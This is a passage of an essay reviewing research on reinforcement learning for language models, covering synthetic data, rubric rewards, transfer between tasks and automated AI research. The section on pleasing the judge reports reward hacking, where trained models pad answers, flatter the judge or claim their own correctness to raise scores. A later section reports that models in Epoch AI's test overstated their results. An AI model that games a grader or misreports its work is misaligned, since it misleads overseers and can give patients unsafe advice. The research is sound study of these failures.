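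Some of that text can be synthetic. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that skills missing after pretraining are hard to add later without something close to more pretraining. Even in models with 8 billion parameters, the simplest two-step reasoning without written-out steps began to appear only after a trillion tokens. The paper therefore recommends mixing reasoning examples, human or synthetic, into pretraining from early on. In Meta's *Thinking Mid-training*, a model inserts explanatory thoughts into ordinary pretraining text. Training on this expanded text improved reasoning before and after the usual RL. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies and reports, likewise concludes that the reasoning data often determine whether the later stages of training succeed.

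This makes the Skeptic's claim harder to interpret. He contrasted RL with pretraining on human text, but a recent base model may have been pretrained on a lot of model-written reasoning too. RL could then bring out an ability that the model already had but had not learned from human text.

### When a model sets the problems

R1-Zero generated its own attempts at problems supplied to it. This kind of RL can run short of suitable problems, just as pretraining can run short of text. In self-play proper, new challenges arise as the player improves. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned without any human games because each version of the program faced an opponent as good as itself. Shen and colleagues note that language models can't yet start from nothing in this way. There are so many possible sentences that an untrained model would almost never write anything worth rewarding.

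A pretrained model can at least set its own problems. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method, one model writes short programming puzzles and solves them, and its answers are checked by running the code. The model gets no reward for setting puzzles that it always or never solves, so the puzzles should get harder as it improves. It still relies on human text for its initial training and on a programming language that people built.

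In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topics and asked it to write eight programs on each. Every program had to generate a family of problems at adjustable difficulty, put them into words and check the answers. One program fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path from corner to corner with the lowest total, which a short algorithm can compute exactly. After quality checks, 418 programs remained, and they used 16,000 problems from these to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

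The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. Its average on the 2024 AIME rose from 9.8% to 14.0%, although it was trained on puzzles rather than contest mathematics. Using more kinds of problems helped when the total number of problems was held constant. Checking answers with code also worked much better than relying on model-written solutions.

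Part of the gain on BIG-Bench Hard arises because He and colleagues took some of their topics from its tasks. A stronger model also wrote the problems, and their difficulty did not adapt to the learner, so the method is closer to setting exercises for a student than to self-play. It does show that developers can easily produce large numbers of checkable problems, so the supply of human-written questions need not become a second data wall, at least for puzzles of this kind.

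### The cost of learning from pass or fail

R1-Zero's training worked without the tree search that the Skeptic expected RL to need. The model generated each attempt straight through and was scored at the end. If its attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the whole run generated about 53 billion tokens, or 0.3% as many as in Kimi K2's pretraining text. Generating a token takes more compute than reading one, but RL on this scale was clearly feasible.

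The philosopher Toby Ord raises a better objection in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that a model in pretraining can learn roughly 3 bits from each token. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it passed or failed, and that result gives it at most 1 bit. An agent's task may take a million tokens and still yield no more than 1 bit. Ord estimates that RL is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less efficient overall. A result provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, each result provides about 0.08 bits, and at one in a million, about 0.00002.

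By this measure, the 5.3 million marks that R1-Zero received held less than a megabyte of information. Pretraining on Kimi K2's text at 3 bits a token would supply nearly 6 million megabytes. Yet those marks helped raise R1-Zero's AIME accuracy by 62 points. Ord accepts that some bits are worth far more than others, because whether an answer was right nearly always matters to the task, while much web text teaches a model little beyond the wording of a hasty comment.

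R1-Zero could not have learned a large body of new facts from so little information, which fits the view that it mostly learned to use what it already knew. But RL can still build skill. Ord points out that DeepMind's RL programs reached superhuman level at Go and Atari games. He expects RL's gains to be narrow, with deep ability in the areas that laboratories train on and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, is more optimistic. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that RL is already producing some generalization in practice.

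Developers may also be able to avoid very long training tasks. OpenAI's Deep Research is a product that writes reports from web searches. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher on training methods, infers that RL made its model reliable at the individual steps, while prompting and longer runs combined them. He doubts that RL would work well if the only reward came after hours or days of work.

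### The record in programming and mathematics

GPT-4 scored 1.7% on SWE-bench in 2023. Guo and colleagues report 49.2% for the finished DeepSeek-R1 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset screened by human reviewers. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but the difference in tasks cannot explain a gap this large. The improvement from R1-Zero's 43.2% to 49.2% came from a mixture of RL and training on examples, including general programming data.

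Progress in mathematics has been more dramatic. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Patel counts hundreds of important results from AI that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to reach for decades.

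Developers can train later models on these solutions, which are new information rather than rewordings of human text. Patel concedes that most of the successes are on problems suited to checking, such as finding counterexamples, and that models have done little to create new theories.

The results do not show whether RL created the ability. A system that works for 88 hours can make a very large number of attempts, and with a good checker it needs only one to succeed. Its success could come from ability added by RL or from pass@k with a very large k. To tell which, researchers would need the base model and the training record, and the leading American laboratories rarely release either. Ord notes that they don't usually publish even the length of their training attempts. OpenAI disclosed little about Deep Research's training beyond saying that it used the same RL methods as for its first reasoning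 model, on tasks involving a web browser and Python.

DeepSeek's account is unusually detailed, and Interconnects lists other published recipes that use RLVR, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. But Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that outside researchers are quickly losing the ability to study the full process at frontier scale because it requires too many resources. The experiments that can best distinguish new ability from old are therefore mostly run on small models, while the most impressive results come from large models whose training is secret.

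## Whether it works where answers cannot be checked automatically

No program can tell whether a short story is good or a business plan is wise, so the Skeptic's objection about win conditions still applies to most human work. The Believer's answer could extend to this work in three ways: a model could judge the attempts, skills learned on checkable tasks could carry over to uncheckable ones, or AI could automate AI research and discover training methods that need no checker.

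### A model as judge

In 2023 the Believer had only an impression that models judge better than they produce. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, turned this into something they could measure. A model writes N answers to one request, compares them in pairs and picks the one that wins most often. A stronger outside model then scores the pick:

generation-verification gap = average quality of the model's pick from N answers − average quality of a single answer

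A model that picked at random would have a gap of zero. Two small Qwen models (an open-weight family from Alibaba) had a positive gap in short fiction, even when choosing between only two stories. The gap grew with the number of stories and was larger for the larger model. However, the gap is closely related to pass@k, because the model always picks a story it could already write.

To train on the gap, a developer has to turn judgements into a number. The usual way is a rubric reward, in which a judging model marks an answer against a written list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula:

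reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose a model recommends all 780. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, two judges might mark it like this:

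| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Not met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the sum, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Says the values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
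| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Not met | Not met |
| **Reward** | 5.3 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The careless judge sees the sum and overlooks the missing note, so a dangerous answer earns nearly half marks.

Gunjal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on about 20,000 medical questions and one on about 20,000 science questions, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their best version, the judge received the checklist and gave one overall score. Compared with using a judge that had no checklist, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

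In a smaller HealthBench experiment, a model trained on plain scores reached 23.9%. This rose to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer and 32.0% when it had a checklist written without one. A checklist based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%, about the same as checklists written by people. The judge therefore did better with outside information, as one of Patel's readers had argued in 2023. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench comparison, so some of that 31% may come from learning what this particular judge scores highly. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

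### How a model learns to please its judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. The biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that contain claims of their own correctness. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good answers and the judge scores the longest one highest. Training then makes long answers more likely, because the update depends only on the total score. If the model learns to pad its answers more easily than it learns medicine, the score can keep rising after quality has stopped improving.

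A developer can detect this by having a stronger judge mark the same answers. If the training score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, a judge's fixed bias can't be the explanation, because it would shift every score by a constant, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of check on models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models. In medicine, the share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With a stronger training judge, the panel rejected only 15% to 21%, and the share did not grow. These results count against the Believer's suggestion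 that a mediocre judge may be preferable.

The stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the checklists were flawed too. When the three frontier models compared medical answers using the checklist, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the checklist, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of questions. Training had made the answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing what a good answer should contain is easy, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. The three models may also be biased, perhaps towards short answers, and each setting had only one training run. Still, HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion, so a higher score is weaker evidence of better medical advice than it seems.

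When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, its score on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of its stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest one half the weight. A frozen copy of the starting model compared eight stories in pairs, and each story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat.

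This method kept improving a 4-billion-parameter model past 1,000 steps, whereas training against a fixed checklist stopped helping within a few hundred. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This is the best evidence for the Believer's claim, since the rewards didn't come from a stronger model. But people wrote the criteria, and the trained model won only 40% of comparisons with an ordinary model twice its size, up from 12% before training. Self-judgement made a small model better at something larger models already did well, which is far from producing a good new idea that no existing model has had.

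### Skills that carry over from checkable tasks

A developer could avoid the judge if practice at mathematics also made a model better at writing or giving advice. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) by training copies of one 4-billion-parameter base model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. They varied the prompts and the source of the reward, which was either a check of the final answer or a reward model trained on human preferences. They tested every copy on mathematics, programming and open-ended conversation. For conversation, a judging model compared each copy's replies with another model's.

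| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training raised MATH500 scores by 7.6 points, nearly as much as the 8.2 points from mathematics training, although it did slightly worse on the hardest contest problems. Mathematics training produced 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of this transfer may be shallow, because a base model has had little practice at answering requests, and almost any RL may teach it to do so.

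Training on more checkable data did not close the gap. Another team had trained the same base model on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, and it scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. At this scale, then, training on checkable questions helps with open-ended work, but the gains level off early. The experiment covers only small models writing single replies, so it doesn't show what happens when a frontier model trains on long tasks.

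Frontier models have become much better at long, open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This rise doesn't show how much skill carried over from mathematics and programming, because the laboratories don't publish their training tasks. They may have trained directly on similar projects, with rubrics or human judgements as the reward, and better pretraining and tools may also have helped. To isolate transfer, a laboratory would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training included tasks resembling freelance work. The rise does show that the lack of a win condition has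 not prevented AI from doing such work.

### Tasks that nobody can rerun

In June 2026 Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that being able to check the result is not enough. He says a task must also be grindable, meaning that a developer can reset it and run thousands of attempts in parallel. He uses this to explain why models had improved so slowly at using a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block them if they tried to practise on its real checkout page. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but this took a lot of human labour. Patel also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, so the slow progress only partly supports his explanation.

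His point follows from how RL works. DeepSeek's algorithm needs several attempts at the same question. Other algorithms, including the one Yin and colleagues used, can learn from one attempt per question by estimating the expected score, but they still need thousands of attempts. An election or a new company gives one result after months or years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see what mattered. People learn from such experience because they need far fewer examples. Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient in training as humans.

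The laboratories are betting that they won't need to train models on elections. Patel says they expect millions of checkable tasks in thousands of different environments to teach a model general problem-solving, such as how to make progress for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. The model could then learn an unfamiliar job from what it reads and does during a single long session. Patel calls this an open question but doubts that the effect is strong enough. He cites Dario Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The early plateau that Yin and colleagues found somewhat supports his doubts, while the rise on the Remote Labor Index fits the laboratories' hopes.

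Patel himself proposes that models keep learning after release. One technique, on-policy self-distillation, starts with a model that has worked on a job for a week, with the whole record in its context. Training then adjusts a copy that lacks the record to make the same predictions. This needs no checker, but it does depend on the first model having drawn the right lessons. He also suggests, more speculatively, that a model could build a simulation of its job and practise there. That would be self-play in a fuller sense than most of what the 2023 essay discussed, but it would help only as far as the simulation resembled the real world.

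### Automating AI research

The remaining possibility is to automate the research that improves AI. If this greatly sped up progress, new methods could make models better at everything, including work that nobody can check or repeat. Patel came to this view quickly. His essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* appeared in June 2025, and earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026 he wrote that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

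Patel's argument starts from AI's success in mathematics. AI's weakness at creating theories matters to mathematicians, who care more about new concepts than about long lists of settled conjectures. But AI laboratories mainly care whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure that. Patel thinks much of AI research consists of persistence and combining known ideas. He cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

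He also cites evidence that research is already speeding up. After three months inside Anthropic, METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

By Patel's standard, however, AI research is only partly grindable. A laboratory can run thousands of small experiments in parallel, but it can't repeat its largest training run thousands of times. Small experiments can also mislead. Mohri and colleagues found that strict data filters helped small models and held back larger ones, so an automated researcher that tested only small models would have chosen the wrong data for larger ones.

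In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments. On eight open-ended AI research problems, a model designed the experiments and a separate, fixed coding agent ran them. Sherburn compared the results with the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

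The best models' efficiency on this test, meaning how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores still double about every 15 months. Sherburn gave the models the problems, so the test doesn't measure how well they choose what to work on.

Epoch AI set a harder task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method. Models seem to be much better at designing experiments for a given problem than at finding a new approach.

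Models are also weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' proposals fell well short of the work researchers published the following year. This is weaker evidence, because a good proposal might be one that nobody else was about to pursue.

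On 24 November, Patel answered several critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader had seen no such abilities at work, and Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he argues that narrow skill at AI research would be enough, because the results of that research apply widely. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for text and images generally.

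Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel's main answer is the loss on text kept out of training, which is easy to measure and is what pretraining is meant to reduce. He also proposes tests such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. These are reasonable measures, but none of them covers running a company, and the problem Wu raised did occur with the medical checklists. As for where better data would come from, he says past gains came from improved filtering and synthetic data, which AI researchers can develop without expertise in other fields. His study with Han supports this only for filtering.

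In October, Nathan Lambert had made a more moderate forecast in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026). He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, and thinks it reasonable that AI will automate pretraining research, at least on model design and data selection, in two to three years. But he expects this to make the current kind of model cheaper and easier to experiment with, not dramatically different in nature. So he and Patel agree about much of the automation but disagree about what automated researchers will discover. For Patel to be right about tasks that nobody can rerun, those researchers would probably have to find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and the Epoch AI result is a poor sign for that so far.

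Other forecasters are divided too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.
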